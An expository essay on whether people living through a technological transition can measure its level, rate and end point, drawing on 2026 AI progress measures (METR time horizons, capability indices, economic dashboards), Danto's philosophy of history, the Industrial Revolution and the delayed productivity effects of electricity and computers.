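# Can people living through a technological transition measure its progress from inside it?

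## What would it mean to measure a transition from inside it?

A technological transition is a period in which a technology changes how a large part of an economy or society works, as steam and coal did in Britain. Unlike historians, who can study the whole record of a past transition, people living through one have the record only up to today. They want to know how much has changed, how fast it is changing, whether the pace is increasing, and how much change is still to come. Much of this measuring is now about artificial intelligence (AI). Companies, research groups and government economists publish figures on AI's progress that don't obviously agree.

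Three findings from the autumn of 2026 show the problem of measuring a transition from inside it. In October, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported no significant speed-up of its AI research, according to the Russian technology site ixbt.com in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). On November 5, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It found that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). In mid-November, *AI Economic Indicators*, a set of public dashboards from Stanford Digital Economy Lab, still reported "no decisive evidence of transformation at present".

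Anyone who took these as three answers to one question would have to conclude that somebody was wrong, or dishonest. But nobody needs to have been. Google DeepMind looked at its own research, METR looked at a different company's, and the Stanford economists looked at things like output, productivity and interest rates. One laboratory can speed up while its rival doesn't, and both can speed up well before anything shows in national statistics. There is also a gap between failing to detect a speed-up and showing that none took place. (That the three findings *can* all be true doesn't make them true, of course.)

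### Level, rate, acceleration and position

Suppose a technology's performance was 4 units two years ago, 6 a year ago and 10 today. Its level is 10 units. Its rate is how much the level changes per year, which was 2 units in the first year and 4 in the second. Its acceleration is the change in the rate, which here has doubled. Real measurements have errors, sometimes large ones, but all three quantities describe the past and present, so past data can in principle determine them.

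The same figures can suggest that AI barely matters yet or that it is growing very fast, depending on whether one looks at the level or the rate. *Anecdotes Everywhere, Evidence Almost Nowhere* (2026), from the newsletter Second Thoughts, uses Anthropic's revenue as an example. By mid-2026 that revenue was 0.037% of the world economy, but it had grown from $1 billion a year at the start of 2025 to an annualised $47 billion. At that pace it would equal the entire world economy by the end of 2029, which the newsletter says is obviously not going to happen.

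Acceleration causes more trouble, partly because "twice as fast" compares two rates and leaves out what happens next. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes a "3X acceleration" as one in which the progress that took a year between 2018 and 2024 would take four months. That leaves open whether the pace is still rising. In the example above, today's figures would be the same in either of two cases. The rate may have risen once, from 2 units a year to 4, and will now stay there, which would make last year a trend break (the date of a lasting change in a series' growth rate) and next year's level 14. Or the rate may double again, which would make next year's level 18.

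The choice of scale matters too. A quantity that goes 5, 10, 20, 40 adds more each year than the year before, so on an ordinary scale it is accelerating. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal multiples, it is a straight line and isn't accelerating at all. Both descriptions are correct, and people who use the word "exponential" loosely tend to slide between them. (The series 4, 6, 10 speeds up on either scale, since its growth went from 50% to 67%.)

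A total can also accelerate when none of its parts does. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, added up the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, and found that it grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised 8-fold in 2026 to date. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so as Anthropic's share of the total rose, the total's growth rate moved closer to Anthropic's. Todd left open whether Anthropic could keep growing tenfold a year once it made up most of the total. If it could, the industry as a whole would have accelerated without any change in Anthropic's growth rate.

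Position is the share of the transition that is already over, which is the current level divided by the final level. If the technology is at 10 units today, its users are halfway through the transition if it eventually stops at 20, but only 0.5% of the way through if it stops at 2,000. The current level is the same in both cases, and the recent rate and acceleration might be too.

The shape of a growth curve can sometimes show a little about how far a transition has progressed. Many technologies grow along something like an S-curve, slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. The simplest formula for an S-curve gives the percentage growth rate as *r*(1 − *L*/*K*), where *r* is the initial growth rate, *L* the present level and *K* the final one. When *L* is 10, the growth rate has already fallen by half if *K* is 20, but by only 0.5% if *K* is 2,000, so an observer who remembered the initial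 rate could tell those two cases apart. Telling a *K* of 200 from one of 2,000 would be much harder, because the growth rate would have fallen by 5% in one case and 0.5% in the other, and few real data series are clean enough to show that difference. This method also assumes that the technology follows that particular curve. It might instead grow steadily and then stop abruptly, or a new invention might start a second S-curve just as the first flattens out. The data can't rule out these possibilities in advance, so the estimate of the final level comes mostly from the formula.

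People name very different end points for the transition. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) defines "transformative AI" as an economic transformation at least as significant as the Industrial Revolution, in a vastly shorter time. Mogensen and Stockton's *Beyond benchmarks* reports that Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, thinks there is a good chance that the world of 2050 will differ from today's as much as today's differs from that of hunter-gatherers. The same year of progress would be a much smaller fraction of Cotra's transition than of one that stopped at the Stanford lab's minimum. Tracking the distance to a chosen milestone is useful, but it only measures progress toward that milestone, and the transition may stop short of it or run far past it.

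### Inside the period and inside the company

Everyone alive now is inside the AI transition in that they don't know how it will end. Far fewer people are inside the organisations that build the technology, either because they work there or because they have been invited in to look. These two senses of "inside" are easy to confuse, but they limit what a person can know in different ways.

Outsiders see what companies release. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, responding to METR's assessment in remarks reprinted by ETV Bharat, wrote that outside observers and policymakers struggle to gauge the rate of progress because most of the research happens within the leading laboratories. Companies also decide when to publish test scores, usually when they release a model. Cotra worries, as Mogensen and Stockton report, that a company well ahead of its rivals could keep releasing products only slightly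 better than theirs while its unreleased models, which it may be using internally, pull far ahead. The public record would then show a steady rate of progress during a period of rapid acceleration.

A milder version of this has already come up. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz uses METR's data to note that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that there was a single jump in level and the pace otherwise didn't change. That argument fails, he notes, once the internal models are included. A one-time jump and a lasting change of pace have very different implications for next year, and the public didn't have the data needed to tell them apart.

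Insiders have their own limits. McCandlish, with access to more or less everything at Anthropic, still wrote that it is hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up the company's research. An employee of one laboratory may know almost nothing about another's unreleased models. Internal files also don't help insiders measure position, which depends on where AI will eventually stop. A researcher at Anthropic has much better data than a newspaper reader on the current level and rate of improvement of Claude models, but knows no more about that endpoint.

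### Inputs, capabilities, use and effects

One might measure a technology's progress at four stages. Inputs are the money, chips, data centres, electricity and researchers' time that go into making it. Capabilities are what it can do in tests. Use is who has taken it up, for what and how heavily. Effects are the resulting changes in productivity, wages, jobs, prices or health.

These can indicate very different amounts of progress at the same moment. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, looked at three of the four for the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. Investment in data centres had climbed sharply. Adoption was growing rapidly, though most firms were using AI lightly or not at all. The effects on jobs and productivity growth appeared small so far. These findings are compatible because each stage takes time to lead to the next,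 and may never do so. Investors can waste their money, a capable model can go unused, and a firm can use one without getting more done.

Measuring further down the chain gets closer to what most people care about, but the results also depend more on causes unrelated to AI. Second Thoughts gives the example of Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask each other questions. The number of questions has collapsed, and AI chatbots have surely contributed, but the site had been declining for over a decade and some of its troubles are older than chatbots. The question counts alone therefore don't show how much of the fall is due to AI.

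Economists call an indicator *leading* if it tends to move before the thing they want to know about, and *lagging* if it moves afterwards. The same indicator can be both, depending on what they want to know about. Scores on AI tests are a lagging indicator of spending on chips and, if the tests are any good, a leading indicator of changes at work. A leading indicator gives earlier notice than a lagging one, but it is less certain because its link to the eventual outcome may not hold.

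The Stanford Digital Economy Lab wants both early signs of AI's effects and direct measures of them. When it launched its dashboards in June, its director, Erik Brynjolfsson, warned in a press release that "we cannot afford to rely on anecdotes or lagging indicators of AI's effects" (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026). Yet the lab's tracker of economic transformation deliberately uses direct measures of economic impact rather than what the lab calls "more leading, speculative indicators". To get both, the lab runs several dashboards side by side, including one on adoption, which it treats as a hint of where effects may appear next.

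In AI, the end of the chain feeds back into the beginning. Revenue from users pays for more chips. More unusually, AI companies use their own models to write the code and run the experiments that produce the next models. AI R&D acceleration is the factor by which this use speeds up the development of better AI. If it is large and growing, the pace of every later stage could change quickly, which is why METR and Google DeepMind both looked for it, and why Cotra wants the public to see figures on productivity inside AI companies in particular. It is also the part of the chain that outsiders can see least well.

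### Benchmarks, capability indices and time horizons

Most claims about the pace of AI rest on measures of capability, and three kinds come up constantly.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. It might consist of a few hundred mathematics problems, or of bugs in real software to fix. The score is usually the percentage of tasks a model gets right. Scores are comparable only between models that took the same test under the same conditions, so if one model scores 60% on one benchmark and another scores 40% on a different one, the scores don't show which model is better. Once models solve nearly every task, the benchmark is saturated, meaning that it no longer distinguishes between them or shows the limits of what they can do. Researchers then replace it with a harder one, whose scores aren't comparable with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally,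 A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* complained in 2025 that this left no consistent measure for drawing a long-term trend line.

A capability index is meant to fix that by combining many benchmarks on one scale. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, which Todd describes as 37 benchmarks in one. Roughly, the method uses models that took several of the tests to estimate how hard each test is relative to the others, then places every model on the common scale, including those that took only some of the tests. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scores about 154, with a margin of error from 151.5 to 158.4, in the data behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. A score is meaningful only in comparison with others, such as how many points separate two models or how many points the best model gains per year.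 Anthropic has its own version, the AECI, on which METR based its estimate of a doubled pace, and Google DeepMind has an internal index built from 92 tests.

A time horizon measures AI models in a unit people already understand, human working time. METR timed expert software developers on a range of tasks, then gave the same tasks to AI models, according to The Indian Express's account of METR's chart. Models mostly succeed at tasks that take a person a minute and fail more often as the tasks get longer. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person takes, at which a model is predicted to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. For Claude Opus 4.5, a late-2025 model, METR's estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The first figure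 means that the model has an even chance at tasks that take an expert nearly five hours, not that the model itself works for that long. The two figures differ by a factor of more than ten, so a time horizon quoted without its success rate is close to useless.

Fox argues in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that the level on METR's chart is also less important for policymakers to watch than the slope, because if the trend continues, it hardly matters whether a model's true horizon is 12 hours or 16. The arithmetic supports this. If horizons double every four months, going from 12 to 16 hours takes less than two months. A mistake about the slope matters far more, since over two years, doubling every four months multiplies the horizon by 64, while doubling every seven months multiplies it by about 11.

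## Did people in earlier transitions know what they were living through?

Some people who lived through earlier large technological changes wrote down what they thought was happening, and historians can compare those accounts with what came next. But some philosophers doubt that people can know the importance of their own times, however good their information.

### The ideal chronicler

The best-known argument for that doubt is in the philosopher Arthur Danto's *Analytical Philosophy of History* (1965). Danto imagined an ideal chronicler who knows the whole past. The chronicler also knows everything that happens at the moment it happens, even in other people's minds, and writes it down instantly. Danto argued that it still couldn't write an ordinary history book.

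Historians often use what Danto called narrative sentences, which describe one event by referring to a later one. "The Thirty Years War began in 1618" is an example. A chronicler in 1618 could record that some men had thrown officials out of a window in Prague, and every angry letter that followed, but not that a thirty-year war had begun, because the thirty years hadn't happened yet. For the same reason, nobody could have recorded at Isaac Newton's birth that a great scientist had been born.

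A recent philosophical reply, *What did Danto show?*, accepts all this but denies that it matters much in practice. It distinguishes two reasons why full information might not be enough. First, the fact in question may not be settled yet. In 1618 it was neither true nor false that the events in Prague had started a thirty-year war, so no amount of research could have answered the question. Second, the observer may lack a concept needed to interpret the evidence. In 1831 Charles Darwin spent hours looking for fossils in a Welsh valley and missed the scored rocks and moraines that a glacier had left all around him. He later wrote that a burnt-down house did not tell its story more plainly than the valley did. The reply concludes that neither problem is a reason to stop investigating, because everybody already knows that unsettled matters have to wait, and investigating is usually how people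 arrive at better concepts.

The reply doesn't discuss levels and rates of change, but its distinction easily applies to them. The output of British coal mines in 1800, and its increase since 1790, were settled facts by the end of 1800, so an ideal chronicler would have known both exactly. It could also have recorded that growth had sped up over the past twenty years, if it had, but not that growth had sped up *for good*, because that depends on what came afterwards. Claims about trend breaks are therefore narrative sentences, and so are claims about position, which depend on where the transition ends. Danto's argument doesn't rule out knowing the level, the rate or the acceleration so far. Real people often don't know those either, but usually because nobody has counted.

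### Two million diplomatic cables

Danto's argument also leaves open how often people misjudge the importance of events in practice. Some events, such as the moon landing and the fall of the Berlin Wall, looked historic at once and still do. *Predicting history* (Risi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) used a large set of events that people had judged twice, once at the time and once decades later. The data came from the archives of the US State Department, which had kept 1,952,029 cables to and from its embassies from 1973 to 1979. Professional historians later selected 1,723 of these, fewer than one in a thousand, for the official published record of American foreign policy. The study treated each cable as a stand-in for an event and the historians' selection as the later judgment of its importance.

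The researchers estimated how important a cable had seemed at the time from 22 pieces of information its senders had attached to it. A secret classification raised the score, as did the marking "Cherokee", which meant the cable needed the attention of the president or the secretary of state. Tags for routine administration lowered it. The researchers set the weights by hand after reading hundreds of cables, and acknowledge that their choices were subjective.

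They then tested how well a high score predicted that historians would select a cable. They measured this with the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged cables that historians selected) and recall (the share of selected cables that the method flagged). It is high only if both are high. On a sample with equal numbers of selected and unselected cables, the best F1 score was 0.86. With 50 unselected cables for every selected one it was 0.33, and with 100 it was 0.24. On the full collection, which had 1,132 unselected cables for every selected one, it was 0.05.

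The diplomats' judgement was the same in every sample, but some samples contained many more ordinary cables that could be mistaken for historic ones. Suppose a rule catches 80% of the historic cables and wrongly flags 1% of the others. In the balanced sample, it would flag 1,378 historic cables and 17 ordinary ones. In the full collection, it would flag the same 1,378 historic cables and about 19,500 ordinary ones, so about 93% of the flagged cables would be false alarms. Anyone who tries to pick out turning points from the daily news has the same problem. The diplomats did rather well at the very top of the scale, where eight of the ten highest-scoring cables concerned major events such as the Iranian Revolution.

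Perhaps the diplomats' markings were just a poor guide. To get closer to Danto's chronicler, Risi and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on the cables from 1973 to 1978, including their text, and showed it which ones historians had selected. They tested it on the cables from 1979. Its F1 score was about four times that of the importance markings, but it was still poor. Historians had selected 168 cables from that year. The model flagged 200 cables, of which 27 were among the 168, and so it missed 141. (The importance markings had flagged 770 and found 17.)

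Of the model's 173 false alarms, 83 concerned the same subjects as cables it had correctly flagged, and the historians may have left them out to avoid repetition. One cable the model missed had the second-lowest score of all those the historians selected. It was part of a review of the department's policy against hiring gay people, but it had no secrecy classification and looked like routine administration. Scholars now see it as part of the history of gay rights, much of which hadn't happened yet in 1979.

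Judging technological change is a different task, though. A cable usually reports a discrete event, such as a meeting or a crisis, to people who may need to act on it. A technological transition consists largely of changes that nobody would send a cable about, like a slightly better loom or one more mine switching to steam. Markings for secrecy and urgency are also an indirect measure of long-run importance, and historians of foreign policy have their own interests. Most importantly, the study tested whether people could pick out single events, not whether they could follow a trend. A diplomat in 1979 who couldn't tell which cable would matter to historians could certainly tell that the price of oil was rising.

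### Why the economists expected growth to stall

The Industrial Revolution in Britain is a better test. Historians usually date it from about 1760 to the 1830s or 1840s, when machines, factories and coal-fired steam engines spread through much of British industry. Adam Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776, Thomas Malthus his essay on population in 1798, and David Ricardo his *Principles* in 1817. These economists, among the most famous in history, all expected growth to stall. The historian Wrigley (2003) explains in *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution* why this expectation was sensible.

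Smith thought it impossible to measure the profitability of investment precisely, so he used interest rates to compare it across countries. The English government could borrow at 3% in peacetime, while the government of Holland, a richer country, could borrow at 2%. Smith concluded that a country uses up its best investment opportunities as it grows richer, so returns fall until it has acquired its "full complement of riches" and can advance no further. He thought Holland was close to that point and England somewhat behind.

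The comparison was a good one, because England had been following the Dutch path for two centuries and the Dutch economy had stopped growing. In 1700 about 34% of the Dutch lived in towns of at least 5,000 people. England still hadn't reached that share in 1800, when the Dutch share had fallen below 30%. Smith did notice that English commerce and manufactures had been "continually advancing" since the reign of Elizabeth I. The Open University quotes this passage but observes that his book doesn't describe an economic take-off in his own day. There may have been no take-off to describe at that point. Wrigley reports that the economic historian Nicholas Crafts later estimated growth in output per head at just 0.01% a year between 1760 and 1780.

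Malthus and Ricardo had more general reasons for pessimism. Malthus argued that an unchecked population grows by multiplication while the food supply grows at best by addition. Ricardo argued that as the population rises, farmers have to cultivate poorer land or put more work into the old land for a smaller return, and that these diminishing returns eventually reduce both wages and profits.

Wrigley attributes all this to a shortage of energy. Almost everything in the economy these men knew, including food, fodder, wool, leather, timber and fuel, came from plants or from animals that ate plants. Land growing wood to smelt iron couldn't also grow wheat to feed the ironworkers, so each step of growth made the next one harder. Coal removed that limit by letting people burn the product of millions of years of plant growth instead of the current year's. By one rule of thumb that Wrigley cites,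 using a ton of coal a year frees a hectare of land that would otherwise be needed for firewood. British mines were producing more than 20 million tons a year in the early nineteenth century, so coal was replacing the firewood from some 20 million hectares of woodland, about the area of Great Britain.

The economists had a fair idea of how rich England was and knew that it had been growing, but they misjudged how much further it could grow. Predicting that required a theory, and in their theory land set the limit. Better statistics on cloth or wages wouldn't have corrected this. Statistics on coal might have, but only for somebody who already suspected that coal could lift that limit. In that respect the mines were a bit like Darwin's moraines. Events also took a long time to refute the theory. John Stuart Mill was still worrying about diminishing returns in the mid-nineteenth century. Macfarlane,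 in *E.A. Wrigley and the Riddle of the World*, quotes Wrigley's judgement that until almost that date it was reasonable to fear that England would stagnate as Holland had.

### What everybody else noticed

Riello and O'Brien (2004), in *Reconstructing the Industrial Revolution*, surveyed a wide range of testimony, including about 90 diaries and travel books by foreign visitors, a sample they admit is not fully representative. They concluded that few educated Britons in the decades after 1815 realised that their country was going through a change of worldwide importance. Their list of famous people who seem to have been unaware of it includes Jane Austen, Wordsworth and Byron, as well as the economists Smith, Malthus and Ricardo.

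Geography partly explains this. Industry was concentrated in a few districts, and much of southern England, East Anglia, Wales, Scotland and Ireland looked the way it always had. The aristocracy lived mostly in the countryside and spent the season in London or Bath. Politicians knew something of industry, but they paid closer attention to overseas trade, for which they had official figures.

Before the first census, in 1801, a significant minority of educated people thought that Britain's population was stagnant or falling. It was actually rising, and by the early nineteenth century it was growing at about 1.7% a year, fast enough to double in just over 40 years. Danto's argument doesn't apply to this mistake, because the number of people in Britain was a settled fact and everyone understood the concept, but nobody had a count. The census then provided one every ten years, and officials began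 to worry instead about the cost of supporting so many poor people.

Foreign visitors noticed more, perhaps because they had their own countries to compare with Britain. Alexis de Tocqueville, approaching Manchester, described thirty or forty factories rising on the hilltops. Flora Tristan, a French socialist, wrote that the sight of a 500-horsepower steam engine filled the soul with terror. Most visitors also deplored the smoke, the slums and the working conditions. They were less good at predicting where industrialization would lead. Charles Dupin, a French professor of mechanics, thought France could do what Britain had done, only faster. The economist Michel Chevalier complained that travellers admired the size of the factories and the height of the chimneys without asking what had caused so much wealth. Some visitors couldn't look closely because factory owners were afraid of industrial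 spies, and a gun factory in Birmingham turned away even the King of Saxony.

The late spread of the term "industrial revolution" is weak evidence that people at the time didn't see what was happening. In the chapter *The classical economists* (2016), Wrigley treats it as indirect evidence of this, pointing out that the term came into common use only towards the end of the nineteenth century. But Riello and O'Brien trace the term to French, Belgian and German observers, beginning with one named Otto in 1799, and both Engels and Marx used it in the 1840s, long before the historian Arnold Toynbee and others made it standard in English. People can also notice a change without agreeing on a name for it. The economist Maneschi mentions that Thomas Carlyle called his own period the "Age of Machinery".

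In *Rehabilitating the Industrial Revolution* (1990), the historians Berg and Hudson reject the idea that people failed to notice the change. They write that many contemporaries "appear to have had little doubt" about its scale and importance. They quote Patrick Colquhoun, who wrote in 1806 that British manufactures had progressed astonishingly over the previous thirty years, and that the speed of this progress since the start of the war with revolutionary France "exceeds all credibility". They also quote the reformer Robert Owen, who wrote in 1820 that nobody would dispute that the nation's productive power had increased enormously, but that the lack of proper data made it impossible to estimate the increase very accurately.

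Riello and O'Brien name the same two men, Colquhoun and Owen, as the exceptions to the general lack of awareness. So the two pairs of historians agree that some people saw a great change, but they disagree about how many did, and a couple of quotations can't settle that. Owen seems to have judged his own knowledge about right. He was sure of the direction of the change, had a rough idea of its size and knew he didn't have the numbers.

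### Ricardo changes his mind

The change would have been hard to miss in the textile districts. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) reports that spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s and about 300 hours by around 1795. Cotton grew from about 1% of the British economy in the early 1780s to 7–8% in 1811–13. At first workers benefited, because cheap yarn created much well-paid work for weavers, who turned it into cloth on hand looms at home. Many who lost jobs in spinning moved into weaving. Many economists of the time came to think that new machinery would always be similarly painless.

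Power looms then spread in Britain, from about 2,400 in 1813 to 14,150 in 1820 and at least 100,000 by 1833. A hand-loom weaver's weekly wage fell from 240 old pence in 1806 to 99 in 1820, and weavers repeatedly petitioned Parliament about it. They were right that something terrible was happening to their trade, but power looms can't have been the whole cause, because wages had started to fall well before there were many of them.

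As late as 1819, Ricardo told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. In 1821 he added a chapter to the third edition of *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, saying he had been mistaken. He gives the example of an employer who spends £13,000 a year on wages and makes a profit of £2,000. One year the employer sets half his men to building a machine. The next year he makes the same profit but has only £5,500 to spend on wages, because the rest of the money has gone into the machine. Ricardo had previously assumed that whatever raised owners' income would also raise the total output that supported workers, and the example shows that it need not.

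Acemoglu and Johnson think that events in the cotton industry probably changed Ricardo's mind. He had heard the theoretical argument from the economist John Barton in 1817 and rejected it. Since then he had entered Parliament and served on a committee on poor relief, where he would have come across evidence of the weavers' distress. Their explanation is plausible, but they infer it from timing, and nobody has found the moment when he was persuaded.

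The chapter shows that a careful observer could revise an important belief about the effects of machines while the transition was still going on. It doesn't show that Ricardo foresaw modern economic growth, since he repeats there that food becomes harder to produce as capital and population increase, the reasoning that had led him to expect growth to stall.

### Historians still disagree about the rate

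The rate of growth was hard to establish even in hindsight. Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole published the first thorough estimates in 1962, more than a century after the Industrial Revolution. They found that growth had accelerated sharply in the last two decades of the eighteenth century. Their figures for the early nineteenth century, as cited by Berg and Hudson, put growth at about 3% a year for national output and about 4% for industrial output.

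That picture lasted about twenty years. Harley (1982), in *British Industrialization Before 1841*, concluded that industrial output had grown about a third more slowly than existing estimates indicated. Harley's new index showed growth of roughly 1.6% a year from 1770 to 1815 and around 3% a year from then until 1841. Crafts, who published a full revision in 1985, estimated that national output grew by 1.32% a year between 1780 and 1801. Wrigley calculated that output per head rose by 87% between 1760 and 1831 on Deane and Cole's figures, and by 29% on Crafts's. Those rises are equivalent to about 0.9% a year and less than 0.4% a year.

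On Crafts's figures, growth also barely accelerated. Output per head grew by 0.31% a year from 1700 to 1760, 0.35% from 1780 to 1801 and 0.52% from 1801 to 1831. Historians hadn't changed their estimates of how rich Britain was in the mid-nineteenth century, so slower growth before then meant the country must have been much richer in 1760 than Deane and Cole had thought.

Much of the disagreement about industrial growth is over how much weight to give cotton and iron. To get a single growth rate, historians have to combine them with beer, leather, candles and every other industry, and the result depends on each industry's weight. Between 1770 and 1815 cotton output grew about 23-fold and iron output about 4.5-fold, while most other industries grew between 1.4-fold and threefold. The following table shows how much the weights matter in a simplified case where cotton grows 23-fold in 45 years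 and all other industries double.

| Cotton's share of industry at the start | Growth of total industrial output | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.4-fold | 2.0% |
| 6% | 3.3-fold | 2.7% |
| 12% | 4.5-fold | 3.4% |

These shares have a historical basis. Harley cites an estimate that cotton made up just under 2% of industrial output in 1783, excluding building, food and drink. For his 1955 index of British industry, Walther Hoffmann had no data for many industries, so he assumed they grew at the average rate of those he had data for. This effectively doubled the weights of cotton and iron, from about 6% each to about 12% each.

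Deane and Cole also overstated the fast-growing industries, but for a different reason. They had no direct measure of output for the manufactures that Britain traded, so they used the volume of imports and exports. Harley notes in *Foundations of British Quantitative Economic History* that the acceleration they found in the 1780s and 1790s is, arithmetically, just the acceleration of foreign trade, which they then used to partly explain their finding. Cotton goods rose from 6% of British exports in the mid-1780s to 42% in 1814–16, so an index based on trade was bound to reflect the cotton boom. Deane and Cole's series for textiles grew by only a third between 1770 and 1800, while their index of manufacturing more than doubled.

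Falling prices distorted Deane and Cole's figures for the nineteenth century. Cotton became much cheaper as output rose, so its share of the textile industry's value added grew far less than the quantity of cloth did. Their textile index kept the weights of 1801, so by 1841 cotton made up about three quarters of the index, although it accounted for only about 40% of the value added.

Berg and Hudson don't trust the lower figures either. Crafts relied on estimates of how many people worked in each occupation, which could be off by as much as 60% for large groups such as industry and agriculture. The estimates came mainly from burial records, which contain little information about the work of women and children, an important part of the industrial workforce. His sample left out metal wares, food processing, chemicals and engineering, among others, and he assumed that services had grown no faster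 than the population before 1801. Berg and Hudson think these gaps probably made growth look slower than it was. That would follow if the missing industries grew faster than the ones Crafts counted, which is possible but hard to check. Later estimates have mostly stayed closer to Crafts and Harley than to Deane and Cole.

Berg and Hudson also doubt that the growth of national output is the right thing to look at. They cite examples from the economic historian Joel Mokyr in which technology and growth went separate ways. Papermaking moved into mechanised factories while growing slowly, whereas coal mining and construction grew at a respectable rate with mostly manual methods. A country could therefore change how it made things well before its total output showed much of a change. (Electricity and computers, too, took decades to show up in productivity figures.)

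### What they saw and what they missed

Another of Mokyr's examples, which Wrigley repeats, helps explain how witnesses could be excited when the statistics were unremarkable. In it, a modern sector makes up 10% of an economy and grows at 4% a year, while the other 90% grows at 1%, so the whole economy grows at 1.3%. The modern sector needs 74 years to become as large as the traditional one, and even then the overall growth rate is only 2.5%. People living among the mills would see local output double every 18 years, even though perfect national accounts would show very little out of the ordinary for decades.

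People living through the Industrial Revolution noticed the new machines and the growth of towns. The number of towns with more than 20,000 inhabitants rose from 15 in 1801 to 63 in 1851. Weavers and mill owners knew that their trades were changing radically. By 1821 David Ricardo, the leading economist of the day, had changed his mind about machinery and concluded that it could harm workers.

Nearly everyone failed to foresee that the country as a whole would go on growing. In Wrigley's view, the revolution lay less in any acceleration than in "the absence of any deceleration". On all previous experience, the rate of population growth should have pushed living standards down, but output per head kept rising slowly. Nobody in 1800 could have observed that growth was not going to stop. Even with perfect figures, they would have seen output per head rising at about the same slow pace as earlier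 in the eighteenth century, which was as consistent with Smith's forecast as with what actually happened.

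## Why do economic statistics register a new technology late?

In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in the New York Times Book Review that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics" (source traced in Stand-Up Economist, *Solow's computer age quote*). American companies had been buying computers for decades, yet output per hour was growing more slowly than it had in the 1950s and 1960s. Economists call this the Solow paradox.

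Economic statistics can register a new technology late for three different reasons. The gains may not exist yet, because companies haven't learned to use the technology. They may exist but take a form that the statistics leave out. Or they may already be in the statistics, but economists can't yet tell them from ordinary ups and downs. All three have happened before and could be happening with AI.

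### Forty years of electric motors

One explanation of Solow's paradox is that there weren't many computers. *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett 1999) lists this first among common explanations. By the late 1980s computers made up about 5% of American business equipment by value, according to *The Productivity J-Curve* (Syverson 2022). That was more than 25 years after the invention of the integrated circuit, and the share had been half as large ten years earlier. If computers had been 50% more productive than the equipment they replaced, the productivity of all equipment would have risen by 2.5%, or about a quarter of a percent a year over a decade, which is easy to miss.

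Electricity had been just as slow. David (1990) found that in 1899 only 3% of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery. Both shares took roughly two more decades to reach 50%. Devine (1983) estimates that motors provided about 78% of the capacity for driving machinery in 1929, 45 years after a factory first used one.

Productivity followed the same timetable. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, looked at growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more labour and capital don't explain. In American manufacturing it was less than 1% a year for about three decades, and then more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929.

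The delay came mostly from the buildings. In a steam-powered factory, an engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts ran from the shafts down to the machines. Owners who bought electric motors at first kept most of the shafts and belts. In this system, called group drive, each motor turned a section of shafting that served several machines. The large gains came with unit drive, in which every machine had its own motor. Factories then no longer needed the shafts or the heavy walls that held them up. Engineers could arrange the machines in a single-storey building in the order of the work, and could change one department without stopping the rest. But these changes required a new factory, and it rarely paid to knock down an old one that still worked. Electricity from the regional utilities also didn't become much cheaper until after about 1914.

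So for most of those decades the statistics were right. Even a perfect statistical office wouldn't have found the gains in 1905, because they hadn't happened yet.

Even the surge of the 1920s isn't entirely electricity's doing. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages, adjusted for prices, were 50 to 70% higher after 1920 than ten years before. Employers had new reasons to save labour and to keep reliable workers. David and Wright think the two changes together made the decade extraordinary. They also show that productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 groups of industries, which is what one would expect from a cause as general as electric power. (It is also what one would expect from higher wages.)

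### Investment that nobody counts

Redesigning a factory, retraining staff and rewriting a company's procedures all take work that creates something of lasting value, which economists call intangible capital. National accounts mostly don't record it. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) shows that this omission makes measured productivity first too low and then too high.

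Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make $100,000 of goods a year. For two years it moves ten of them off production to reorganise the business around a new technology. The ten then return to production, and each of the 100 workers now makes $106,000 of goods a year.

| Year | Goods produced | Unrecorded reorganisation | Measured productivity | True productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10.0m | none | 100 | 100 |
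| 2 | $9.0m | $1.0m | 90 | 100 |
| 3 | $9.0m | $1.0m | 90 | 100 |
| 4 | $10.6m | none | 106 | about 104 |

In years 2 and 3 the firm looks 10% less productive, although its workers are producing as much as ever, because nobody counts a tenth of what they make. In year 4 its productivity appears to rise by 18%. The true gain is smaller, because the firm now has $2 million of intangible capital. If capital normally earns 10% a year, $200,000 of the extra output is the return on that investment. Plotted over time, the error dips below zero and then climbs above it, roughly like a letter J.

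For a whole economy, Syverson gives a simple formula, which assumes that intangible and ordinary capital grow at the same rate:

true growth = (1 − *η*) × measured growth + *η* × (growth of intangible investment − growth of the capital stock)

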